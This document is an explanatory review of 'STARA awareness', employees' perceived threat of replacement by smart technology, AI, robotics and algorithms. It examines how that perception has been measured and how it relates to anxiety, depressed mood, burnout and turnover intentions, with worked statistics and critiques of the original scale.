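# STARA awareness: how the perceived risk of being replaced by technology relates to anxiety and well-being at work

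## What is STARA awareness?

STARA awareness is the extent to which an employee believes, and worries, that technology could take over their job or harm their career. The letters stand for smart technology, artificial intelligence, robotics and algorithms. Brougham and Haar, two management researchers in New Zealand, coined the term. In *Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms (STARA)* (2018), they asked how employees saw the technology that experts expected to replace them, and whether people who saw a threat also felt worse. Other researchers have since studied much the same perception, often under other names, and linked it to anxiety, depressed mood, burnout and the wish to quit.

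STARA covers a mixed group of technologies. Brougham and Haar's examples include supermarket self-checkouts, driverless vehicles and Clearwell, a legal program that analysed and sorted 570,000 documents in two days. "Smart" usually means able to acquire and apply knowledge autonomously, a definition that Oosthuizen (2022), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, takes from computer science. But the machines differ a lot in how much they do unaided. Ellwart, Birke and Paul (2026), in *Shifting Skills in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, count the da Vinci surgical robot as STARA, although a surgeon steers its instruments from a console throughout the operation. The robot replaced nobody in the operating theatre, but it changed the nurses' work, and one nurse complained that watching robotic arms was boring.

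"Awareness" is an unfortunate name for this perception because it suggests knowledge. Brougham and Haar define it in one place as the extent to which employees feel that technology could replace their job, and in another as how likely they think technology is to affect their career prospects. Employees can score high without knowing much about robots, because three of the four questionnaire statements are about being "personally worried".

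Knowing about a technology, believing it could do your job, worrying about it and actually being replaceable by it are different things. Ana, an invented example, processes supplier invoices for a building-materials firm that has just bought software to read invoices and match them to orders. She may know exactly how the software works because she has tested it, yet doubt that it could do her job, since she spends half her day phoning suppliers about missing deliveries. She might also believe it could do her job and not worry. A human-resources manager in Brougham and Haar's sample expected technology to take over the routine parts of recruitment and thought this would free people for more complex work. Or Ana might worry a great deal because of one headline. Researchers use the term "automation exposure" for whether machines can in fact do most of her work, which depends on her tasks and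 the machines, even if she has never heard of the software.

STARA awareness covers Ana's belief and her worry, but not her knowledge or her exposure. People can overestimate or underestimate their exposure. Roll, De Witte and Wang (2023), in *Conceptualization and Validation of the Occupation Insecurity Scale (OCIS)*, point out that the same automation can frighten people who have no objective reason for fear and leave others confident while their profession is disappearing.

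### Where the idea came from

Estimates of exposure came first, and the best known is from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which covered 702 American occupations. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not, depending on whether they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks involved. They then described every occupation using nine ratings from O\*NET, a US database of what jobs involve, for abilities that machines lacked, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations to predict the labels from the ratings, and used it to calculate a probability of computerisation for all 702. Occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they classed as high risk, accounted for 47% of US employment,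 including most workers in office and administrative support, Ana's field.

These results depend entirely on the hand labels. When Frey and Osborne tested the classifier on labelled occupations they had held back, it scored about 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This is good evidence that the experts judged consistently, but only later events could show whether their labels were correct.

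The 47% was also not meant as a forecast of job losses. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) objected that readers had taken it for one, and said they had estimated only what was technically possible and had given no timeline. They are right that they estimated only technical possibility, but the 2013 paper does mention "perhaps a decade or two" and treats the probabilities as a rough timeline. Other researchers who started from the same method got much lower figures, 9% in a study from Mannheim and 14% in one from the OECD. Both studies used data on individual workers, whose tasks can differ within one occupation.

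Brougham and Haar also opened with a bolder claim, that technology could take a third of existing jobs by 2025. They cited Frey and Osborne and a news article for it, and Oosthuizen later repeated the figure with the same two references. But the forecast came from Gartner, a technology research firm whose research director announced it at a conference in October 2014, as Barajas (2014) reported in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*. The year 2025 has now passed. Occupations once rated fully automatable have been more likely than others to grow slowly or shrink, according to Cedefop's *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a much milder outcome than Gartner predicted. The forecast's accuracy matters less for the psychology, because people can worry about a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

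Brougham and Haar added a reason, taken from research on career planning, why such forecasts should affect people who still have their jobs. In the account they used, people plan a career by combining what they know about their own interests and talents, the opportunities open to them at work, and the family life and leisure they want. If the opportunities may disappear, the rest of that knowledge is no longer useful for planning. Their example is someone who loves vehicles and has a talent for driving long hours, neither of which helps once vehicles drive themselves.

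Earlier studies had linked career planning to having a career strategy, career strategy to career satisfaction, and career satisfaction to self-esteem at work and career commitment. Brougham and Haar therefore expected employees who felt threatened by STARA to be less satisfied with their careers, less attached to their employers and more inclined to leave. They also expected lower mood. This seems the weakest step in their argument, and they supported it with research on a different subject, job insecurity.

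### Job insecurity

Job insecurity is the perceived threat, from any cause, of losing one's current job or the things one values in it, together with worry about that threat. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s. In their review, *Job Insecurity and the Changing Workplace*, Lee, Huang and Ashford (2018) stress that job insecurity concerns a person's current job with their current employer, and that the person does not want the threatened change.

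Researchers divide job insecurity in two ways. The first is by what the employee might lose. Ana may fear that the firm will dismiss her (quantitative job insecurity), or that it will keep her on but with lower pay or no chance of promotion (qualitative job insecurity). The second is by whether she thinks either outcome is likely (cognitive job insecurity) or feels anxious about it (affective job insecurity). A clerk with savings and another job offer can be nearly certain of dismissal and still be quite calm. Lee and colleagues found 11 different measures of job insecurity in 130 studies. Several of these measures combine the different aspects, even though perceived likelihood and worry relate differently to other variables.

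The career-planning argument is about prospects, but Brougham and Haar adapted their questions from an existing job insecurity scale. *Technological advancement and job automation*, Cambridge University Press' plain-language account of the study, describes the result as a standard job insecurity measure focused on technology. Since most of the questions are about worry, the wording alone should produce some connection with other bad feelings.

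Technology raises one fear that ordinary job insecurity does not cover. If Ana's firm closes, she can look for the same work at another firm, but if invoice software spreads everywhere, that work may no longer exist. Roll and colleagues call this fear occupation insecurity. Global occupation insecurity is the fear that the whole occupation will disappear, and content occupation insecurity is the fear that its tasks will change greatly.

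### Anxiety and well-being

Anxiety about work is mostly an everyday emotion. *The relationship between perceived AI replacement threat and employment anxiety*, a study of students of English, describes it as worry, tension and unease about future difficulties with employment. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites an American Psychological Association finding that 41% of American workers worried about AI making their jobs obsolete. An anxiety disorder, by contrast, is a diagnosis that a clinician makes when fear or worry is excessive, persists and interferes with ordinary life. A person can worry about automation without having a disorder, and a high score on a workplace questionnaire is not a diagnosis.

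The same caution applies to "depression" in this literature. Brougham and Haar measured it by asking how much of the time, over the past few weeks, people's jobs had made them feel depressed, gloomy or miserable. This is a reasonable measure of low mood caused by work, but it cannot distinguish a bad month from a depressive illness.

Well-being, in the broad sense used here, is how well a person feels and functions. Studies of STARA awareness measure it through:

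- anxiety, stress and depressed mood;
- burnout, above all emotional exhaustion (the feeling of being drained by work) and cynicism (indifference or a distant attitude towards it);
- satisfaction with one's job, career or life.

Many studies also measure commitment to the employer and turnover intention, the wish to quit. These are attitudes to a job, and they can differ from well-being. For example, a cheerful employee with good prospects elsewhere may still want to leave.

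### Other names for the same perception

Most newer studies use the term "AI awareness". *The Association between Artificial Intelligence Awareness and Employee Depression* credits the concept to Brougham and Haar, although they asked about a wider set of technologies. Hotel research often uses "AI and robotics awareness", which *Influence of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Awareness on Employee Creativity* treats as a subjective sense of threat. In *Threat of technological disruption and turnover intention in Egypt*, Khalifa and Shehata (2025) use the clearer name "perceived threat of technological disruption" and measure it with three of Brougham and Haar's four statements in Arabic. Closely related concepts include "AI job replacement threat", which *When AI threatens future careers* applies to students who don't yet have jobs, and "workplace AI replacement anxiety", the term used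 in *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*.

A questionnaire's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Qiao (2026), in *AI-induced job crafting*, reviewed 15 studies and found that "AI awareness" variously meant exposure to AI, a perceived threat or opportunity, and knowledge of AI. In the questionnaire used for *Artificial intelligence literacy and associations with thriving at work among nurses*, awareness means the ability to recognise and understand AI, so a high score indicates skill. Li and Sun (2026), in *How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance*, divide AI awareness into hindrance and challenge sides. People score high on the challenge side if, for instance, they agree that the uncertainty AI brings to their job will help them learn.

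The word "threat" is also used inconsistently. *What is Work For?* (2026) classes workers as seeing a high threat if they think AI or automation is at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, whether or not this troubles them. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) uses the word to include losses of control, expertise and professional standing. Studies with the same words in their titles may therefore have measured different things, while nearly identical questions may appear in studies whose titles use different words.

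### The statistics in brief

Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires, and most of it is reported using a few statistics. A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Among Brougham and Haar's 120 employees, the correlation between STARA awareness and depressed mood was 0.25. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so differences in one score account for about 6% of the variation in the other. The link is modest, and we can't tell from the correlation which of the two came first.

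A standardised regression coefficient, written $\beta$, compares people who are alike on certain other measured characteristics. It estimates how many standard deviations higher a person tends to score on the outcome if they score one standard deviation higher on the predictor. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Brougham and Haar found a $\beta$ of 0.25 for depressed mood after allowing for gender, education, ethnicity, working hours, time with the employer and job insecurity. Given the spread of scores in their sample, an employee who scored about three-quarters of a point higher on STARA awareness would be expected to score about a fifth of a point higher on depressed mood.

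Cronbach's alpha describes the questionnaire itself, by showing how far the answers to its questions hang together. In its standardised form, for $k$ questions whose answers correlate with one another at $\bar{r}$ on average,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Brougham and Haar's four questions had an alpha of 0.85, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.59 between questions. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7, but higher is not always better. Khalifa and Shehata report 0.97 for their three questions, which implies an average correlation above 0.9, so people are giving almost the same answer three times. A high alpha also doesn't show that the questions measure what they are meant to measure.

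Khalifa and Shehata studied 348 Egyptian employees. They proposed that feeling threatened by technology makes people insecure about their jobs, and that this insecurity makes them want to leave. Job insecurity is the mediator, the variable through which the threat is thought to affect the wish to leave. Researchers estimate such an indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients for the two steps, so invented values of 0.5 and 0.4 would give 0.2. Age was the moderator, a variable that makes a link stronger or weaker, and the indirect effect was weaker among older employees. The study was cross-sectional, meaning that everyone answered all the questions at one time, so multiplying the coefficients cannot show that the steps happened in the proposed order. People may be more pessimistic about their job's future because they already want to leave.

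## How was it first measured, and what did the first study find?

Brougham and Haar surveyed New Zealand employees in 2015 and published the results online in January 2017 and in print in 2018. They chose service workers because automation and cheap foreign labour had already cut jobs in farming and manufacturing, and they expected STARA to affect services most. Research assistants approached more than 200 organisations and distributed 420 questionnaires, on paper or online. They got 120 back, a response rate of 28.6%.

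The respondents were 32 years old on average, and 69% were women. They had been with their employer for 4.9 years on average and worked about 35 hours a week. The assistants looked for a broad range of service employees but did not choose them at random, so the results can't show how common any view was among New Zealand workers. The results can give a rough idea of whether people who felt more threatened also felt worse.

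### The four statements

Brougham and Haar first defined STARA for respondents, as technologies "expected to change some workplaces and jobs within the next 10 years". The definition listed automation where the article's title has algorithms. (Haar, in *How do employees feel about the 4th industrial revolution*, later included both and wrote the acronym as STAARA.) Respondents then thought about their current job and rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In paraphrase, these were:

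1. I think STARA could replace my job.
2. I am personally worried that STARA will be able to do what I now do in my job.
3. I am personally worried about my future in my organisation, because STARA is replacing employees.
4. I am personally worried about my future in my industry, for the same reason.

A person's score is the average of the four answers. Suppose Ana, the invoice clerk, agrees that the new software could replace her job (4), disagrees that she is worried about her present tasks (2), is neutral about her future at the firm (3) and disagrees that she is worried about her industry (2). Her score is

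$$\frac{4+2+3+2}{4} = 2.75$$

A colleague who doubts that software could do the job (2) but is neutral on all three worry statements (3, 3, 3) also scores 2.75, so the score does not show how the two differ.

Brougham and Haar justified combining the four answers into a single score with a factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. In the version they used, each of the four statements contributes one unit of variation. One dimension accounted for 2.874 of the four units, or 71.9%, and no other dimension reached one unit, the usual minimum for counting it. The alpha of 0.85 also supports using a single score.

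The statements did not contribute equally, though. A loading is the correlation between the answers to one statement and the underlying dimension. The three statements about worry had loadings of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.88, while the one about believing that a machine could do the job had a loading of 0.70. The scale therefore mostly measures worry. It is unsurprising that the three worry statements went together, since they all begin with "I am personally worried". Roll and colleagues doubt that these statements capture anything an ordinary job insecurity scale would miss.

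### Hardly anyone was worried

The average score was 1.7, far below the scale's midpoint of 3 and close to the 1.75 that someone would get by strongly disagreeing with one of the four statements and disagreeing with the other three. According to Massey University's announcement of the survey, *The robots are coming! Shouldn't we be more worried?* (2016), 87.5% of the 120 respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that STARA could take their job. The other 15 people agreed or were neutral.

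Scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, so even someone one standard deviation above average scored only about 2.5, which is still on the "disagree" side. Ana's 2.75 would have put her well above most of the sample. One standard deviation below average would be 0.93, which is below the lowest possible score of 1, so scores must have clustered near the bottom of the scale, with a small number of more worried people scoring higher.

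Brougham and Haar had very few frightened employees to study, so when they correlated these scores with mood, they were mostly comparing people who rejected the threat outright with people who rejected it mildly. A narrow range of scores tends to make a correlation smaller, but a few people with extreme scores can make it larger. The published averages and correlations aren't enough to tell which happened here. Either way, the study is weak evidence about people who score 4 or 5.

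Scores were low in a later sample as well as in the 2015 one. Haar reported answers from 505 New Zealand employees, most of whom did not see the technology as a threat to their jobs. The table gives the percentages, with "strongly disagree" counted under "disagree" and "strongly agree" under "agree".

| Statement in the later survey | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My job could be replaced | 67% | 17% | 16% |
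| Worried about what I do now | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Worried about the organisation's future | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Worried about the industry's future | 71% | 12% | 17% |

The average was 2.1, and 23% of the sample had no fear. Massey University's *Career planning will be critical in the age of automation* described a follow-up of 500 employees by the same two researchers as not significantly different from the 2015 and 2016 results. But a rise from 1.7 to 2.1 is about half a standard deviation, which seems more than trivial. It could reflect growing worry or a different mix of people.

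Averages on the scale can also be much higher. In a 2025 study, *When robot knocks, knowledge locks*, 311 employees averaged 3.51 on a Chinese translation that asked only about AI and kept the 1 to 5 scoring. Some researchers have also changed the scoring. *AI awareness and employee boundary-spanning behavior* (2026) uses answers from 1 to 7, so a 3 does not mean the same thing as it does on the 1 to 5 scale.

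### Links with mood and job attitudes

Brougham and Haar measured five outcomes: depression, cynicism, commitment to the organisation, career satisfaction and turnover intentions. The first two concerned well-being. The researchers measured cynicism with five statements from a burnout questionnaire, such as one about having become less interested in one's work.

The first study did not measure anxiety, although the researchers expected the threat of STARA to contribute to "nervousness and stress" at work. Its depression questions come from a questionnaire that the psychologist Peter Warr published in 1990, which also has three adjectives for anxiety: "tense", "uneasy" and "worried". Mielniczuk and Łaguna (2018), in *The Factorial Structure of Job-Related Affective Well-Being*, explain that both feelings are unpleasant, but anxiety is a state of high arousal and depression one of low arousal.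 When they tested a Polish version of the questionnaire, a model with separate factors for anxiety, depression, comfort and enthusiasm fitted the answers better than the alternatives they tried.

Brougham and Haar took their three depression adjectives from Axtell, Wall and Stride (2002). *Familiarity breeds content* followed employees through the introduction of new technology and measured both anxiety and depression, so anxiety questions already used in a similar setting were available. Haar did report a link with anxiety in the later New Zealand survey, but did not give its size.

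The table below shows the main results of the first study. The third column gives intervals calculated from the correlations and the sample size, using the method explained under the table.

| Outcome | Correlation with STARA awareness | 95% interval | $\beta$ after controls | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.41 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Cynicism | 0.33 | 0.16 to 0.48 | 0.34 | 12% |
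| Career satisfaction | −0.32 | −0.47 to −0.15 | −0.37 | 13% |
| Organisational commitment | −0.29 | −0.45 to −0.12 | −0.21 | 4% |
| Turnover intentions | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 9% |

All five links go in the direction Brougham and Haar predicted and are statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a link at least this strong less than 5% of the time if there were no real link. The last column shows how much more of the variation between people the analysis explains when STARA awareness is added to the controls.

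Although the controls included ordinary job insecurity, most of the coefficients are about as large as the plain correlations, because job insecurity and STARA awareness were almost unrelated in this sample (a correlation of 0.11). Brougham and Haar did not control for age at this stage, but added it later as a moderator. Younger people scored higher on awareness, but age can explain little of the link between awareness and depression because age was only weakly related to depressed mood in this group. Controlling for age alone lowers the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.23.

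How precise is a correlation of 0.25 from 120 people? A different 120 employees would have given a somewhat different figure, and a 95% interval shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Correlations can't go above 1, which makes their errors lopsided, so statisticians first convert them to a scale on which the errors are nearly symmetrical:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1+r}{1-r}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1.25}{0.75}\right) \approx 0.255$$

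On this scale the standard error depends only on the number of people, $n$:

$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{117}} \approx 0.092$$

The range 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.255 is 0.074 to 0.437, which converts back to correlations of 0.07 to 0.41.

That is a wide range. At the bottom, differences in STARA awareness would be associated with about half a percent of the variation in depressed mood, too little to notice in practice. At the top, they would be associated with about 17%, which is a lot for a four-statement questionnaire. The best single guess is still 6%. The five intervals also overlap heavily, so the study gives no good reason to think that STARA awareness is more strongly related to cynicism (0.33) than to depression (0.25). The calculation also treats the 120 respondents as a random sample and makes no allowance for the 300 unreturned questionnaires. Worried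 people may have been more or less willing than others to answer a survey on this topic.

Depressed mood was also rare, with an average score of 1.4 on Warr's questionnaire, where 1 means "never". The correlation of 0.25 therefore describes small differences among people who mostly did not feel depressed.

### Younger and older employees

Younger people were more worried. The average score was 1.9 for those aged 30 or under, 1.6 for those aged 31 to 50 and 1.2 for those over 50. Someone who strongly disagreed with three statements and disagreed with the fourth would score about 1.2.

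Brougham and Haar also expected awareness to harm younger workers more, because they have more of their careers left to plan. They found some support for this in job attitudes. The interaction between age and awareness, which measures how much the link between awareness and an attitude changes with age, was 0.25 for commitment and −0.26 for turnover intentions. Based on these figures and the coefficients in the table, the link between awareness and wanting to leave would be roughly 0.56 for someone aged about 20 (one standard deviation below the average age) and close to zero for someone aged about 44. The link between awareness and commitment would be about −0.46 at the younger age and close to zero at the older one.

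They also counted a third interaction, for career satisfaction (0.20), as significant, but it passed only a looser 10% threshold, so it is better to treat it as tentative.

Neither well-being outcome showed this pattern. The interactions were 0.09 for depression and −0.01 for cynicism, neither distinguishable from zero. Brougham and Haar nevertheless listed their prediction about age as supported, although it covered all the outcomes. Their study found that young employees who felt threatened were especially likely to want to leave, but it found no sign that they were especially depressed or cynical. A sample of 120 can easily miss a moderate interaction, so the study doesn't rule out that age makes a difference to mood.

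Their explanation for the job results is that older employees don't have to live with the consequences for long. In *The robots are coming! Shouldn't we be more worried?*, Brougham remarked that people in their 60s probably won't care about redundancy in five years because they are close to retirement. This may be right, but it works less well for a 44-year-old, who has two decades of work left. Settled employees of that age may find it harder to leave their jobs, whatever they think of robots.

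### What people wrote

The questionnaire ended with space for people to write how STARA might affect their job and career, and 67 of the 120 did so. The two researchers sorted the comments into three groups, first separately and then together. They judged that 35 people saw no threat, 18 saw a potential threat and 14 saw a real one.

Many of those who saw no threat pointed to human contact. One bartender wrote that making drinks was "a fine art if you do it the right way". Another said a robot could do the job but thought it would be "a bit weird". People in the same job also disagreed. One storeroom assistant expected no effect, while another thought technology could remove manual handling work and with it the need for a career in distribution.

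Nearly half of the comments (32 of 67) mentioned at least a potential threat, which seems inconsistent with the 87.5% who rejected the idea that STARA could take their job. This may be partly because the people who commented had more to say about technology. The "potential threat" group also included comments about changes smaller than job loss, such as one from a service technician who expected smart technology to help with reports and record keeping.

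The "real threat" label needs similar care, because Brougham and Haar used it for people who knew of STARA in their current job or expected it very soon. A transport manager in this group thought that driverless buses and taxis were already arriving, but couldn't see AI taking over management. A nurse doubted that technology would affect her non-clinical role at all. The coding is also inconsistent in at least one place. The same comment about AI taking over repetitive tasks and data analysis appears word for word under two job titles, coded as a potential threat for a "service delivery manager" and as a real one for a "business analyst". The counts of 18 and 14 are best read as approximate.

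Brougham took the comments as a sign of complacency. In the university's announcement, he called some of them "bizarre" and suggested that "ignorance can be bliss". He and Haar were more careful in the article, where they wrote that nobody yet knew whether the low scores reflected ignorance or "keen insight".

### The limits they admitted

Brougham and Haar asked for larger samples, studies outside the service sector, and research that followed the same people over time. Because everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, they ran a simple check for common-method bias. They concluded that it was not a problem, but the check is too weak to justify that much confidence.

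They also acknowledged that they had started from an assumption, taken from Frey and Osborne, that STARA could remove large numbers of jobs. But they thought technology would probably also create more and different ones.

The last limit is that they never asked anyone about career planning, even though they had argued that STARA harms people by making careers impossible to plan. They admitted that turnover intentions were a poor substitute. An employee can want to leave one shop for another without changing career. Haar's later survey did ask what people were doing about their careers, and found that 44% were looking into new training but only 13% had researched how the technology might affect their current job. Both groups tended to score higher on the four statements, so the people who felt threatened were, if anything, doing more to prepare.

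## Does the scale measure anything beyond ordinary job insecurity?

Brougham and Haar drew both their four STARA statements and their control measure of ordinary job insecurity from the same questionnaire, which Armstrong-Stassen published in 2001. One of the three control questions was "Are you personally worried about your job security?" Although this wording is close to that of the STARA statements, the two scores barely correlated in the first study, and Brougham and Haar took this as a sign that they were measuring something new.

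### The case for a separate construct

The correlation between STARA awareness and job insecurity was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 120. STARA awareness also correlated more strongly than job insecurity with every outcome. Its correlation with depressed mood was 0.25, against 0.18 for job insecurity, and its correlation with wanting to leave was 0.29, against 0.12. Brougham and Haar attributed the difference to what people stand to lose, since STARA might eliminate a whole industry and not just one job.

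However, when they explained why they controlled for job insecurity, they wrote that employees who understood STARA better should feel less secure. They treated the near-zero correlation as evidence for a distinct construct only after that expectation had failed. Their interpretation may still be right, but the correlation would support it more strongly if they had predicted it.

They also cite the transport manager who expected driverless buses but not AI managers as a case of strong STARA awareness without fear of personal job loss. This example doesn't help much, because the manager knew about the technology but would probably have disagreed with most of the scale's four statements.

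The main evidence that the scale measures something beyond ordinary job insecurity is that STARA awareness and job insecurity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. STARA awareness also predicted all five outcomes after controlling for job insecurity, but this adds little because the correlation was already so low.

How firm is that figure? With 120 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.28. Age also hides part of the connection, because older employees in this sample scored lower on STARA awareness (a correlation of −0.29) and slightly higher on job insecurity (0.18). Among people of the same age, the estimated correlation is

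$$\frac{0.11-(-0.29)(0.18)}{\sqrt{(1-0.29^2)(1-0.18^2)}}\approx 0.17$$

Even a correlation of 0.28 would mean the two scores shared only about 8% of their variation, far too little for two measures of the same thing. Among these New Zealand service workers in 2015, worry about technology seems to have been mostly separate from worry about one's job.

### A much higher correlation

Lingmont and Alexiou (2020) got a very different answer in *The contingent effect of job automating technology awareness on perceived job insecurity*. They surveyed 404 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half lived in the United States and over a third in India, and all worked in industries the researchers considered susceptible to automation. Scores on an adapted version of the STARA scale correlated 0.71 with job insecurity. The standardised coefficient was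 still 0.49 after they controlled for demographic variables, expectations of retraining and how authoritarian the employer was.

The 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.66 to 0.76, so chance does not explain the difference between the two studies. Lingmont and Alexiou suggest that automation had become more visible since the earlier study, through news such as Uber's plans for self-driving cars. Average STARA awareness was indeed higher in their sample, at 3.47 compared with 1.7 in New Zealand. They also suggest that people had by then had time to accept that technology could automate their jobs, and they compare this to the stages of grief, which seems a stretch.

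Part of the gap may come from how people answered. Scores varied more in the online sample, which tends to raise a correlation, but this alone would lift 0.11 only to about 0.15. More seriously, some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown. The job insecurity questionnaire included one reversed statement, "I am sure I can keep my job", which insecure people should reject. It fitted so poorly with the other three that the researchers dropped it. They had already removed 87 people for answering too fast or too uniformly, but such checks miss someone who agrees with most statements at a normal speed. Expecting to be retrained also went with slightly higher job insecurity (0.22). The researchers had expected the opposite, and they found the opposite once they included the other variables.

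Measurement error works in the other direction. Random error in two questionnaires weakens the correlation between them, and researchers estimate the error-free value by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities. With alphas of 0.85 and 0.90, this gives

$$\frac{0.71}{\sqrt{0.85\times 0.90}}\approx 0.81$$

A value this high could mean that respondents saw no difference between the two sets of statements. Lingmont and Alexiou didn't test whether the STARA and job insecurity statements formed one dimension or two. They ran a factor analysis on their predictors only, on the grounds that predictors and outcomes should not go into the same analysis.

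The two results are easier to reconcile if STARA awareness is job insecurity with a named cause. Suppose Ana's firm is close to bankruptcy and has bought no software. She will score high on job insecurity and low on STARA awareness. If the firm recovers and then buys the invoice software, she may be just as worried, but now both scores will be high. The two scores will therefore correlate more strongly in samples where technology is the main reason for people's insecurity than in samples where few people blame it. If so, no single study can establish that the scale is distinct, and researchers have to measure both each time, which many don't do.

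Lingmont and Alexiou treat STARA awareness as a cause of job insecurity, as Khalifa and Shehata did in Egypt. If they are right, the two should be highly correlated even though they are different things. They would also be highly correlated if both scales measured the same fear, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using data collected at one time.

### What critics say about the scale's construction

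Roll and colleagues object that Brougham and Haar relied on a single earlier questionnaire to build the scale and held no focus groups or expert interviews to find out what people fear about technology. Brougham and Haar also showed that the answers were consistent (reliability), but not that they reflected what the scale was meant to measure (validity). Roll and colleagues acknowledge that Brougham and Haar never claimed to have validated the scale adequately.

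They conclude that the scale probably measures job insecurity. Their example is the statement about one's future in the organisation, because job insecurity means fear of losing one's job at a particular organisation. The criticism fits that statement well but is less convincing for the one about one's industry. It is also hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.11, which they don't address. They didn't include the four statements in their own survey, so their conclusion is based on the wording.

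The distinction between a job and an occupation reveals another weakness in the scale. The STARA statements cover the respondent's job, organisation and industry, but not their occupation. The building materials industry could thrive for decades while invoice clerks disappear from it and every other industry. An invoice clerk in building materials could then truthfully say that she was not worried about her future in her industry. The statement about "what I do now in my job" comes closest to her real problem. So the scale only partly captures the loss that was supposed to set STARA awareness apart from job insecurity, the kind that a new employer can't fix.

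### Worry on both sides of the correlation

The worry statements make some correlation with anxiety almost inevitable, and a simple calculation shows how large it could be. Imagine that people differ in how prone they are to worry about anything, and that this proneness correlates 0.5 with STARA awareness and 0.5 with anxiety. Suppose also that fear of technology has no effect on anxiety at all. The two scores would still correlate at

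$$0.5\times 0.5=0.25$$

These figures are invented, but 0.25 happens to be the size of the link that Brougham and Haar found with depressed mood.

The problem is worst for anxiety. Warr's anxiety adjectives include "worried", so a study that paired his measure with the STARA scale would partly be correlating one measure of worry with another. This overlap explains less of the scale's links with career satisfaction and cynicism, since the example questions Brougham and Haar give for those measures don't mention worry. But people who are generally gloomy could still answer both sets of questions more negatively.

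Worry is part of the definition of STARA awareness, so a researcher who only wants to find distressed employees can reasonably ask about it. But including it makes it harder to tell from the correlation whether a belief about technology makes people anxious. Analysing the first statement, "I think my job could be replaced by STARA", on its own would help. If people who agree with it also feel worse, the shared language of worry can't be the reason. If the link appears only for the worry statements, the result mainly shows that people who worry about one thing worry about others. Analysing the first statement separately would also distinguish Ana, who thinks software could replace her but isn't very worried, from the colleague with the same total score and the opposite pattern. Brougham and Haar did not report how this statement alone related to mood, although it was the one least closely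 related to the others.

Other researchers have used a question of this type. Stadnicka and Ingram (2023), in *Terra semi-incognita, czyli o sztucznej inteligencji, robotach, automatyzacji oraz technologicznych obawach pracowników*, reviewed 13 studies of employees' fears about technology, including Schwabe and Castellacci's survey of 10,051 people in Norway. Schwabe and Castellacci asked respondents whether a machine could do some of their current tasks. They called the answer "fear of replacement", although the question doesn't mention fear, and found that it was associated with lower job satisfaction. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole literature as an effect of wording. Even with a belief-only question, though, unhappy people may be more pessimistic when they predict what machines will do.

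### A scale built from scratch

Roll and colleagues did the groundwork they found missing in the STARA scale, starting with focus groups in Britain and Belgium. The 11 British participants worked for the University of Oxford or Oxford University Press. In Belgium, one group came from occupations that experts considered easy to automate, such as bookkeeping, and another from safer ones, such as nursing. A third consisted of ten former miners, whose occupation had disappeared in the 1970s. The researchers drew their distinction between global and content insecurity from these conversations.

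The researchers then collected 34 existing scales of workplace insecurity and wrote 26 statements. Three academic experts and two employees explained how they understood the statements. After a pilot survey of 167 Belgian employees, the researchers discarded statements that duplicated others or did not clearly fit either global or content insecurity, which left 14. They then removed four more and added one about needing training in technology. The final Occupation Insecurity Scale has 11 statements, six for global insecurity and five for content insecurity.

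The main survey took place in Britain in December 2020. The final sample was 1,373 employees, after the researchers removed 80 people who had answered too quickly or too uniformly. Before asking the questions, the researchers explained the difference between a job and an occupation and checked that respondents understood it.

The first test was whether the statements formed two groups. It used confirmatory factor analysis, which compares the actual answers with those a proposed structure would produce. A structure with one underlying fear fitted poorly, and one with two fitted much better. The two factors still correlated at 0.70, so people who feared for the survival of their occupation usually expected big changes to it as well.

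Next they tested whether occupation insecurity was separate from job insecurity and from career insecurity, which is uncertainty about one's own professional future. A model with five separate factors fitted well, and a model that merged them all into one fitted badly. This shows only that the five measures are not all the same thing. Two of them could still be nearly identical. Global occupation insecurity correlated about as strongly with the fear of losing one's job (0.60) and the fear of losing valued features of it (0.61) as with content occupation insecurity, the other half of its own scale (0.61). A model that merged only global occupation insecurity with the fear of job loss would have been more informative.

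The researchers also wanted a low correlation with a measure of future opportunities, because they saw no reason for the two to overlap. The correlation for global insecurity was −0.02, which they counted as a success. But one of the opportunity statements was "Many opportunities await me in my occupational future", and people who think their occupation is disappearing should disagree with that, so the lack of any relation is strange. It is possibly because the researchers had removed the positively worded statements from their own scale to avoid confusion, which also removed a check on people who agree with everything.

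A better sign of validity is that 165 administrative and support workers, whose tasks Frey and Osborne consider easier to automate, scored higher than 277 people working in education. Their average for global insecurity was 2.35, compared with 1.97 in education, a difference of just over 0.4 standard deviations. The difference in content insecurity was smaller.

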